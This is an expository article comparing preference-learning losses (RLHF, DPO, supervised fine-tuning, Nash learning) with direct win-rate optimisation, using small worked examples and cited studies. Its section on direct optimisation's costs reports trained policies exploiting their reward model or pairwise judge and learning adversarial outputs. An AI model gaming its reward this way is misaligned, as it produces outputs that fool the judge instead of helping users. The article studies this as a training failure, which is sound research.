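# Training losses that track win rate in preference learning, compared with optimising win rate directly

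## Win rate and the losses that stand in for it

Preference learning trains generative models, above all language models, on judgements of which of two outputs is better. A person or another model reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. Training on many such judgements makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that judges prefer. Developers usually apply preference learning late, to a model that already writes fluent text but does not reliably write what people want. They usually judge the result by win rate, the chance that a response from the trained model beats a response from a chosen opponent.

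Several of the most popular training methods minimise a surrogate loss instead of maximising win rate directly. The surrogate takes little compute to calculate from a fixed dataset of comparisons, and developers hope that win rate will rise as the loss falls. It often does, but the common losses do not guarantee this, and a single training step can lower both the loss and the win rate.

### Preference data and win rate

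Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe preference data by the distributions that produce it. These are a distribution of prompts, a distribution of responses for each side of the pair (the two sides may share one), and a labelling rule that gives P(y beats y′ | x), the probability that the judge marks response y as better than response y′ for prompt x. Whoever collects the data chooses the prompts and the sources of responses, but not the labelling probabilities, which depend on the judges. A preference model is a function that gives these probabilities, whether true or estimated. P(y beats y′ | x) and P(y′ beats y | x) add up to one, so a response has a 0.5 probability of beating a copy of itself.

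Write π for the model under evaluation and μ for the opponent distribution, which is the anchor. Then

WinRate(π) = E[ P(y beats y′ | x) ]

where the average E runs over prompts x, responses y from π and responses y′ from μ. It helps to take the average in two steps. Averaging over the anchor's responses first gives each response y a single number, its chance of beating the anchor. Win rate is then the mean of that number over whatever the model generates. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same two steps and call the results expected preference and total preference.

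Win rate doesn't require assuming that responses have an underlying quality score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes this point about policies that draw N responses and keep the best. Their win rate against a stated reference policy is well defined, and data can determine it as long as they identify the preference probabilities for the relevant pairs of responses.

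In an appendix, Zhang and Ranganath use an example small enough to work out by hand. It has one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. Response a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with probability 0.6, and a beats c with probability 0.931. The starting model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the best response is initially the least likely. The starting model is also both the anchor and the reference model that training keeps close to.

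| Response | Probability under reference model and anchor | Average chance of beating the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.872 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.407 |

The entry for a is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931. Weighting the last column by the model's own probabilities gives a starting win rate of exactly 0.5, as it must for any model compared with itself. A model gets the highest possible win rate, 0.872, by always answering a. No training method can reach 1, because the anchor sometimes answers a too and the judge sometimes prefers b or c to a. A win rate of 0.87 is therefore about the best possible on this problem, though it might be mediocre on another.

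One can also stretch the preference probabilities before averaging them. For a strictly increasing function h,

h-WinRate(π) = E[ h( P(y beats y′ | x) ) ]

with the same average as before. Plain win rate is the case where h leaves the probability alone. The other choice that matters in practice is the logit, h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into log-odds and so stretches differences near 0 and 1.

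### Three ways to train on preferences

The oldest of the standard recipes for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from the Bradley-Terry assumption, that each response has a scalar reward r(x, y) and that

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Under this assumption odds multiply along a chain. The three-response example satisfies it: a beats b at odds of 9 to 1, b beats c at 1.5 to 1, and so a beats c at 13.5 to 1, which is 0.931. RLHF fits a reward model to the labelled pairs and then trains the language model to maximise

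E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the trained model π for diverging from the reference model π_ref. The penalty is beta times the KL divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the trained model's own responses.

Azar and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, maximising average reward is the same as maximising logit-win rate against an anchor, even though the reward objective includes no opponent. The logit of P(y beats y′) is r(y) − r(y′), so averaging over the anchor's responses y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The anchor drops out of the maximisation because it only shifts the total.

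Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward r, the model that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) for a language model would mean summing over every possible response. The Bradley-Terry formula, however, only contains the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the model's own probabilities, and fitting it to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

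L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each pair. Before training, the model equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whatever the data. Each training step then raises the probability of winners relative to losers, most strongly for pairs that the log-ratios put in the wrong order.

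This loss averages over pairs in a data set, while win rate averages over responses the model currently generates. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the pairs come from the reference model, so the two distributions of responses match at the start and diverge as training proceeds. With a public data set, they may differ from the start.

Simplest of all is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses. It throws the losers away and trains on the winners as if they were demonstrations:

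L_SFT(π) = −E[ log π(y_w|x) ]

There is no beta and no reference model in the formula, though training normally starts from one.

### Is win rate the only evaluation that counts?

Papers on preference learning report many metrics other than win rate, such as average reward and the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath argue that, when preference data is the only data available, each of these is either a version of h-win rate or a mistake. Their argument rests on two conditions.

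Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and the anchor each have one fixed response. It requires the score to be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that the model's response beats the anchor's. Without this requirement, a model that always gives the losing response could get the higher score.

Prevalence-consistency requires the score of a mixture to be the weighted average of its components' scores. If a model behaves like one system 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the first system's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompt distributions and mixtures of anchors.

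The proof uses the fact that any discrete distribution is a mixture of distributions that each put all their probability on one outcome. If we split the prompts, the model and the anchor this way, prevalence-consistency makes the score a sum of single-case scores, each weighted by how often the case occurs. Preference-consistency makes each single-case score equal to h(P(y beats y′ | x)), so the sum is h-win rate. The converse, that h-win rate meets both conditions, is immediate.

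The proof is sound, at least for discrete distributions, which covers text. It is short because once a score has to be linear in the prompts, the model and the anchor, it can only be an average. A uniqueness theorem of this kind cannot establish that anyone should accept its conditions.

Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs for which the model gives the winner more probability than the loser. In the three-response example, a model with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 ranks all three pairs correctly and has a win rate of 0.601. A model with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 ranks b and c in the wrong order but has a higher win rate, 0.696. Ranking accuracy ignores how much more often the model produces one response than another, which is what a user experiences. This is no reason to stop measuring ranking accuracy, which is a different property from win rate. *Pairwise Reference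 Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines ranking agreement as a quantity of its own, the probability that a model's ordering matches a reference ordering on a specified distribution of pairs, and explicitly does not present it as a complete measure of alignment.

Linearity is harder to accept as a general principle. In the same example, suppose a steady model always answers b, while a mixed model answers a one time in five and c four times in five. Both have a win rate of 0.5, but a developer might well have a view about which to release, because the mixed model gives the best response sometimes and the worst one most of the time. One score that separates them is the average chance of winning among the worst tenth of a model's responses, which is 0.500 for the steady model and 0.407 for the mixed model. This score uses only preference probabilities and the model's own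 response frequencies. It satisfies preference-consistency and fails only because it is not linear.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that a score should be linear in the model's distribution because otherwise it weights preferences by a distribution other than the one the model generates from. This is true of the worst-tenth score in a narrow sense, since it gives no weight to the better nine tenths of responses. But that score still takes its frequencies from the model, so a score can account for how often responses occur without averaging over all of them.

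The condition also rules out any credit for diversity. If two models each give a single fixed response and score equally well, a model that alternates between the two responses must get the same score. Yet people who want several different drafts or ideas from a model value variety.

The omission has practical consequences. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a policy with a good average can still fail systematically on some prompts, for some annotators or in safety-critical cases. They replace the average with convex risk measures, functions from mathematical finance that put extra weight on bad outcomes. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies showed no statistically significant drop in preference win rate, and their safety results improved. If that holds more widely, developers can reduce the worst failures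 with little loss in win rate, but they can't use win rate alone to choose between such policies. The uniqueness result is therefore best read as a claim that h-win rate is the only evaluation of average performance that preference data supports without further assumptions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even someone who accepts both conditions still has to choose h and the anchor.

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, Zhang and Ranganath prove that all strictly increasing h share the same best models, and that these models are best against every anchor. In the example, the best model always answers a. The proof applies only to the optimum, which real training never reaches. The ranking of imperfect models can change with the anchor, even when judges are consistent and the data has no noise. The steady and mixed models tie when the anchor is the reference model. Against an anchor that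 always answers c, the steady model has a win rate of 0.600 and the mixed model 0.586. Against an anchor that always answers a, the mixed model does better, with 0.155 to the steady model's 0.100.

Something similar happens with full-sized models. The widely used benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared all pairings of 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as judge. The rankings depended on which model was the fixed opponent. For the triplets of models examined, the judge's verdicts were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) on 4% to 8% of prompts. The models' overall win rates showed no such circles, but their sizes still differed from what consistent preferences would produce, by enough to reorder models.

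Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They compared the ranking each anchor produced with the ranking from all pairings, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. Tau was 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the anchor, but only 0.818 with o3, the strongest model in the set. Tau was lower with o3 because it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

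Both studies rank separate published systems, which differ from one another far more than two checkpoints of one training run do, and both rely on imperfect model judges. They do not show how often changing the anchor would change the choice between two training losses, but they are good evidence that a win rate is incomplete without a named anchor. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) raises the same objection to using raw win rates as quality scores when comparisons are few.

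### Two properties, and how the methods fare

Zhang and Ranganath distinguish two properties of a training objective. An objective has win-rate correspondence if every improvement in it also improves h-win rate. It has win-rate consistency if its optimum attains the highest possible h-win rate. A developer who stops training early, or who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss, is relying on correspondence, because consistency concerns only the optimum.

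Objectives that are themselves an h-win rate trivially have both properties. Training on them is called win rate optimisation, or direct win-rate optimisation. In practice, it nearly always includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, partly because the preference model is estimated and training could otherwise overfit to it. With the penalty, neither property holds in its pure form, but weaker versions do.

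Regularised correspondence means that an improvement in the objective brings a higher h-win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference model. The objective is the h-win rate minus beta times the divergence, so it cannot rise unless one of them improves. Regularised consistency means that the optimum has the highest h-win rate among all models at least as close to the reference. Any model that was as close and had a higher h-win rate would have a higher objective. In the three-response example, with plain win rate and a KL penalty, the optimum has a win rate of 0.520 at beta = 1 and 0.818 at beta = 0.1, and its win rate approaches 0.872 as beta goes to zero.

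Zhang and Ranganath classify four methods. One is Nash learning, which comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It replaces the fixed anchor with an opponent that is also trained to win, and it looks for the equilibrium of the resulting game.

| Method | What training optimises | Correspondence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Average reward minus a KL penalty | Regularised | Regularised |
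| Nash learning | Win rate against a trained opponent, with KL penalties | Regularised | Regularised |
| DPO | Likelihood of the labels on preference pairs | No | Regularised |
| SFT on preferred responses | Likelihood of the winning responses | No | No |

The entries for RLHF hold for logit-win rate, under the Bradley-Terry assumption and with an accurate reward model, but not for plain win rate. If the mixed model is changed slightly so that it gives answer a 18% of the time and answer c 82%, its win rate is 0.491, below the steady model's 0.500. Its average reward is still 0.063 higher, because log-odds weight a's lopsided wins more heavily. Leaving the KL penalty aside, moving from the steady model to this one improves the RLHF objective and lowers win rate, even with a perfect reward model. An RLHF run evaluated on plain win rate, as most are, therefore also has a mismatch between its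 objective and its evaluation, though a milder one than DPO's.

At the unpenalised equilibrium of Nash learning, the policy wins at least half the time against every alternative. This is a strong guarantee when preferences are cyclic and no single response is best, but the policy may not have the highest win rate against a given anchor. For example, suppose a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time and wins exactly half its comparisons with an anchor that always answers b, while a policy that always answers a would win all of them.

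DPO has consistency because its derivation starts from the RLHF optimum, and Azar and colleagues confirm that DPO and RLHF share the same optimum under the Bradley-Terry assumption. However, DPO lacks correspondence because its loss measures how well the model's log-ratios predict labels. Away from the optimum, those predictions can improve while the model's own responses get worse.

The optimum of SFT on preferred responses also falls short of the maximum win rate. When both responses in each pair come from the anchor, each response appears among the winners in proportion to its frequency under the anchor times its chance of beating the anchor. A perfectly trained model reproduces that distribution. In the example, the probability of answering *a* rises from 10% to 17.4%, *b* stays at 50%, and *c* falls to 32.6%. The model's win rate is 0.535, compared with a possible 0.872, and more data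 of the same kind would not raise it.

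## Optimising win rate directly, and what it costs

Training on win rate itself avoids both the ceiling on SFT and the gap between DPO's loss and its evaluation. But win rate is an average over responses sampled from the model, and ordinary differentiation cannot be applied through the sampling step. Zhang and Ranganath use the policy gradient, the usual solution in reinforcement learning, which needs only sampled responses and a numerical reward for each one.

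### The policy gradient of win rate

Take a single prompt, and write q(y) for the average chance that response y beats the anchor. Win rate is then the sum of π(y) q(y) over all responses. With a fixed anchor, q does not depend on the model's parameters, so only π(y) changes during training:

∇WinRate = Σ ∇π(y) · q(y) = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) · q(y) = E[ q(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The middle step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to replace a sum over every possible response, which nobody could compute for a language model, with an average over the model's own responses. We can estimate that average by sampling.

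Probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. We can therefore subtract any number b that does not depend on y:

∇WinRate = E[ ( P(y beats y′) − b ) ∇log π(y) ]

Here y comes from the model and y′ from the anchor. The baseline b is commonly an estimate of the model's current win rate on the prompt. Responses that do better than the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Without a baseline, the average update would be the same, but every sampled response would become more likely, and it would take many more samples to tell which increases were larger.

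For each prompt in a training batch, the current model generates one response and the anchor generates another. The preference model gives the probability that the first beats the second. Zhang and Ranganath query their judge with the pair in both orders and average the two results. The training program subtracts the baseline from this probability, along with beta times log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) if there is a KL penalty. It then multiplies the result by the gradient of the first response's log-probability and averages over the batch to get the update.

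In the three-response example, suppose the model generates a and the anchor generates b. The preference probability is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.5, so a gets a weight of +0.4. If the model generated c instead, the weight would be −0.1.

After the update, the old responses no longer come from the current model, so the next step needs new ones. Zhang and Ranganath train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used variant that takes several small updates from one batch and limits how far each can move a response's probability.

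### Why RLHF needs no opponent

Replacing P with h(P) gives the gradient of any h-win rate. With the logit transform and the Bradley-Terry assumption, the bracketed term becomes r(y) − r(y′) − b. The opponent's reward r(y′) only shifts the total, so it adds nothing but noise to the gradient. RLHF can therefore drop it and score only the model's response.

This shortcut does not work for plain win rate, because σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) does not separate into a term for each response. Training has to sample opponents or, as Zhang and Ranganath suggest, use a separate model that predicts q(y) directly.

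At the start of training, when the model equals the anchor, r(y) and r(y′) have the same variance, so keeping the opponent's term doubles the variance of the reward. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without the term, on two datasets at four values of beta. Dropping the term gave a higher win rate in five of the eight settings. The largest gain, from 51.8% to 70.5%, came with the smallest beta on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On the other dataset, OpenAssistant, keeping the term gave a higher win rate at beta = 0.1 (73.1% against 66.7%). Less noise seems to help when the KL penalty is weak, but eight pairs of runs scored on 100 prompts each are too few to establish much more.

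### Good responses that are rare

The example shows how slowly this gradient can work. Give each response one adjustable number, its logit, and make the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits (the softmax function). The gradient for the logit of y is then

π(y) · ( q(y) − WinRate )

| Response | Probability | Advantage over the average | Gradient for plain win rate | Gradient for average reward (RLHF) |
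|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | +0.372 | +0.037 | +0.214 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.029 |
| c | 0.4 | −0.093 | −0.037 | −0.185 |

Response a is four times as far from the average as c, but c is four times as common, so their gradients are equal in size. A gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of a from 0.100 to 0.105 and the win rate from 0.500 to 0.503. The RLHF gradient is about five times as large, because log-odds cover a wider range than probabilities. The same beta therefore restrains RLHF less than it does plain win-rate training.

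The factor π(y) makes learning especially slow when the best response is very unlikely. Suppose there are only two responses, the better one beats the other 90% of the time, and the anchor always gives the worse one. With steps of size 1 and no sampling noise, the better response takes about 17 steps to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 10%, about 137 if it starts at 1%, and about 1,270 if it starts at 0.1%. Sampling makes this worse, since a batch of 16 responses has a 98% chance of not including a response with probability 0.1%. Real language models share parameters between responses, so training on related responses can raise a rare one's probability sooner than these figures suggest.

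Similar dynamics appear in large training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, borrows an equation from population genetics in which the log-odds of a behaviour grow in proportion to g · p(1 − p). Here p is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and g is its reward advantage. The two-response problem above follows the same equation. Reflection AI measured p and g before reinforcement learning began, and could predict whether a given reward would amplify or suppress a particular misbehaviour.

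### When the responses are nearly tied

The gradient also shrinks when all the responses a model is likely to give have similar chances of winning. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general bound for any reward with a limited range:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

V(x) is the average reward on prompt x, L is the response length, γ measures how much the network's outputs change when its parameters change, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. The bound applies to win rate because a chance of winning lies between 0 and 1. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. This happens even when the responses are poor, so a model whose answers to a prompt are uniformly bad gets almost no signal from that prompt. The same holds for PPO at the start of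 each round of updates.

Razin and colleagues then tested two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to those prompts. Neither higher learning rates nor a different sampling temperature solved the problem. The runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient of the whole batch, but these prompts still contributed little to it compared with the others. A short phase of SFT did help, because its gradient does not depend on the spread of rewards. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them.

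The rewards in those experiments were measures such as overlap with a reference text, not win rates, and the models are long outdated. Reflection AI's results suggest the pattern persists. Its researchers modelled reward growth as proportional to the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. After fitting one constant on one run, they predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. A simpler prediction, based on the best reward among several samples, had a correlation of 0.46.

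Pairwise comparison may restore some of the lost signal. When every sampled answer to a mathematics problem is correct, a right-or-wrong reward is the same for all of them, but a judge could still prefer the clearest proof. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) proposes this as a future use of competitive training but does not test it. The drawback is that the reward would then depend on the judge's taste rather than on correctness alone.

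### Sampling noise

Each comparison gives a win or a loss, so the variance of its outcome is at most 0.25. The standard error of a win rate estimated from N independent comparisons is at most 0.5/√N, which is five percentage points for 100 comparisons and one for 2,500. The first gradient step in the example raised the win rate by about 0.3 points. Detecting a change that small at two standard errors would take more than 100,000 comparisons.

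The gradient is also noisy. The push on a in the example averages +0.037, but its standard deviation over single labelled comparisons is about 0.145, so it takes about 61 comparisons for the average push to be two standard errors above zero. If a preference model supplied the exact probability for each pair instead of a win or a loss, about 33 comparisons would be enough.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* considers taking the preference signal either from a learned preference model or directly from one person's choice, entered as 0 or 1. The model's signal is less noisy, but the policy inherits the model's errors. Using a person's choice avoids that bias but adds noise and requires people to be available throughout training. In practice, nearly everyone uses a model. Even with a perfect preference model, noise from sampling responses remains, which may partly explain why direct methods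 have fallen short of their predicted win rates in some experiments.

### Opponents that change during training

The steps above assume a fixed anchor, whereas Nash learning trains the opponent too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, measure a policy's distance from the equilibrium of such a game by its duality gap:

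Gap(π) = (best win rate any policy can get against π) − (worst win rate π can suffer)

The gap is zero only at the equilibrium. In the three-response example, the starting model's gap is 0.872 − 0.128 = 0.745, and a policy that always gives response *a* has a gap of zero. Practical versions of the game usually add a KL penalty for each player. Horwitz and colleagues explain that this penalty guarantees a single equilibrium.

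In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the model. The copy has to stay frozen during each update, because a model's win rate against itself is always 0.5 and has no gradient. For the same reason, developers cannot use the self-play win rate to measure progress and still need a separate, fixed opponent.

Simply switching to the best reply each time does not work with cyclic preferences, because the best replies go round forever. Online mirror descent avoids such jumps by limiting each move. In round t, it finds the policy that maximises

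E[ q_t(y) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where q_t(y) is the chance that y beats the current policy π_t, and η sets the size of the step. The solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(η q_t(y)) and rescales. With η = 1, the first round in the example raises a from 0.100 to 0.144, and the win rate against the starting model to 0.520. The odds of a against c grow by a factor of about 1.6, and the factor would be almost the same if a had started at 0.1%. So the slow growth of rare responses comes from taking gradient steps on logits, and not from win rate as an objective.

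A language model cannot carry out this multiplication exactly, because nobody can compute q_t for every response. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit the new policy by regression. Their method, optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO), samples pairs from the current policy, has a judge mark a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and minimises

E[ ( log( π(y_w) / π(y_l) ) − log( π_old(y_w) / π_old(y_l) ) − η/2 )² ]

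with π_old the policy from which the step starts. Every pair has the same target, η/2, however lopsided the true preference is. The correct values emerge from averaging over many pairs. In the first round, a wins 87.2% of its comparisons and loses 12.8%, so its average target is η/2 × (0.872 − 0.128) = 0.372η, which is η times its advantage. This only works if the pairs come from the policy that defines q_t. A response with probability 0.1% appears in about one pair in 500, so the difficulty with rare responses returns through sampling.

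The squared loss is a surrogate too, so an incomplete fit can lower it without raising win rate, as with DPO. ONPO optimises win rate directly only in that each round's exact solution improves against the current opponent, and new pairs replace the old ones before the next round.

The word "optimistic" refers to a second regression in each round, which assumes that the next round's win rates will resemble the last round's. Under exact updates, this improves the bound on the duality gap after T rounds from order 1/√T to order 1/T, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. But the guarantee covers the average of all the policies, while the implementation keeps only the last one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the last policy may not converge in their version of the game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)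 proves that the last policy converges for a simple self-play policy gradient, and shows that this method is equivalent to an online version of Azar and colleagues' squared-loss alternative to DPO. It also introduces a stabilised variant to address a possible instability that the proof revealed.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO scored 21.2% higher in relative terms than the strongest competing method when training started from Mistral-Instruct, and 9.9% higher when it started from Llama-3-8B. These gains are useful, but the benchmark uses one fixed opponent, so it does not test whether the policy performs well against every opponent, which is the aim of training it through a game.

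### Pairwise judges as the reward

By 2026, several teams were using a language model to compare pairs of answers and supply the reward on tasks where no program can check the result. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) defines each response's advantage as its reward relative to the group's mean, which serves as the baseline.

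The designs differ in what they compare the model's answer with. One set-up in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a high-quality reference answer. Reflection AI compares each response with an anchor response and adds a penalty for length. Its researchers found that the judge's verdicts on pairs worked better as a reward than scores for single responses or preference logits. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, verdicts and logits have the same best policy, so theory alone would not have predicted the advantage over logits.

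*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead takes responses from the policy being trained and compares them with one another, which amounts to self-play. Its experiments varied how much judging each response received, from being scored separately to being compared in groups of three. More judging raised the win rate on hard prompts, but on other prompts most of the benefit came from switching from separate scores to pairwise comparisons.

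A very strong reference answer can weaken the training signal. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a small improvement δ in a response's reward raises its chance of winning by about p(1 − p)δ, where p is its current chance. At p = 0.5 that is 0.25δ, but at p = 0.01 it is about 0.01δ, 25 times less. The signal also weakens when the model nearly always beats the reference answer. GRPO can offset this by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, but that also magnifies any errors in the judge's verdicts.

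### What direct optimisation costs

Optimising win rate directly requires generating responses throughout training, which is often the slowest part, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset generates none. Reflection AI produced over 100 million responses and task attempts in four weeks, on about 10,500 GPUs. These figures cover its whole reinforcement-learning campaign, including coding and mathematics tasks with automatic checks, so they indicate the scale of current practice rather than the compute needed for win-rate training alone. If the opponent is a fixed anchor, developers can generate its responses once and reuse them, but self-play needs new responses on both sides.

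Judging the responses also takes compute. Scoring 16 responses to a prompt takes 16 calls to a reward model, or 32 calls to a pairwise judge that compares each response with one anchor response in both orders. Comparing all 16 with one another in both orders takes 240 calls, because there are 120 pairs. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compute one vector per response and derive every pairwise preference from the vectors, so the number of model calls grows only linearly with the number of responses. Their method can also represent cyclic preferences such as those in rock-paper-scissors, where a fitted Bradley-Terry model would give all three options the same reward and predict a 50% chance for every pair.

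The most serious drawback is that training maximises the preference model's estimate of win rate, including its mistakes. Suppose the preference model in the three-response example is right about every pair except c and b, where it gives c a 0.8 chance of winning instead of the true 0.4. The first gradient becomes (+0.037, −0.080, +0.043). Its largest positive entry is for c, the worst response, because c is four times as common as a. After one step of size 1, the estimated win rate rises to 0.510, while the true win rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4998. Always answering a is still the best policy under the faulty model, so the error does harm during training but doesn't change the optimum.

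With real models the damage can be much larger. Reflection AI's first recipe for this kind of training collapsed because the policy learned to exploit its reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a pairwise judge that gave verdicts without reasoning exploited it severely. Those trained against a reasoning judge also scored well with a stronger judge, partly because they learned adversarial outputs that did well on Arena-Hard too. The KL penalty limits this exploitation, but it also limits real improvement. Label errors can harm DPO as well, but its dataset is fixed, so the policy does not get new chances to find them at every step.

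## Small exact cases in which a lower loss means a lower win rate

DPO avoids most of these drawbacks, but its win rate can fall even as its loss falls. Zhang and Ranganath give two causes: the recorded pairs may not match what the model now generates, and the loss measures how well the model predicts labels rather than how good its responses are. Examples with only three possible responses can show both causes and are small enough to check by hand.

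### Responses missing from the pairs

In the three-response example with beta = 1, suppose the data set contains only comparisons of a with b, and a wins 90% of them, as it should. The DPO loss then depends on the model only through the ratio π(a)/π(b). The loss starts at 0.693 and reaches its minimum, 0.325, when a is 1.8 times as likely as b.

That ratio does not determine the probability of c. A model with probabilities 0.643, 0.357 and 0 for a, b and c has the minimum loss and a win rate of 0.739. A model with probabilities 0.09, 0.05 and 0.86 has the same loss and a win rate of 0.453. Compared with the starting model, the second model has less than half the loss, but a lower win rate and a larger divergence from the reference model.

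*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case. The reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and never gives a third. The data set contains one comparison, between the first two. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the loser has zero probability, so a model that gives the winner 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time minimises it. RLHF cannot produce that model, because its KL penalty is infinite for any model that gives a response the reference model never gives.

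*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability under DPO. This objection is about which minimisers of the loss training can reach, so it is compatible with the claim about which models minimise the loss. It rarely applies to language models, because they give almost every text some probability. It also doesn't apply to the example with only a and b in the data, where c starts with probability 0.4.

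The problem can also occur with more than one pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers data sets in which no response is a winner in one pair and a loser in another. A sufficiently flexible model can then minimise the DPO loss by giving every loser zero probability and every winner any probability above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to text outside the data set.

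### What training does with the freed probability

Gradient descent may not find the bad solutions that the loss permits. If each response has its own logit, training on a and b raises the logit of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. In the example, training stops at probabilities of 0.346, 0.192 and 0.462 for a, b and c, with a win rate of 0.586. The win rate has risen even though c, the worst response, has become more common. Response c gains because the softmax divides the probability that b loses between a and c.

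A small change to the example makes this side effect outweigh the benefit. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with probability 0.9, and the starting probabilities of a, b and c are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Training on comparisons of a with b now lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.673 and the win rate from 0.500 to 0.486. Both fall from the first step. Response b loses 0.056 of probability, and about two thirds of that goes to c, because c started out much more common than a.

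*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. From 500 sampled responses, the experimenters took five correct ones as winners and five incorrect ones as losers. They left out the model's most likely response, which was not a preferred one, but DPO still raised its probability.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by contrast, training on one pair barely changed the probability of any other response. This is probably because when many responses share the freed probability, only those that were already common gain much. When training used many pairs, the probabilities of many winners fell, which the paper attributes to updates for one response also affecting similar ones.

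*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the recorded winners and losers declined gradually during DPO training. The lost probability must have gone to other responses, although this measurement cannot show whether they were worse. As *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out, DPO has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of good responses that are absent from the pairs.

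### When the model cannot adjust each response separately

The mix of pairs in the training data can make the model worse even when every response appears in the data and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove this in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, using a model with one parameter, θ. Three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. All three are equally likely at θ = 0, and raising θ makes the response with reward 1 more likely and the one with reward 2 less likely.

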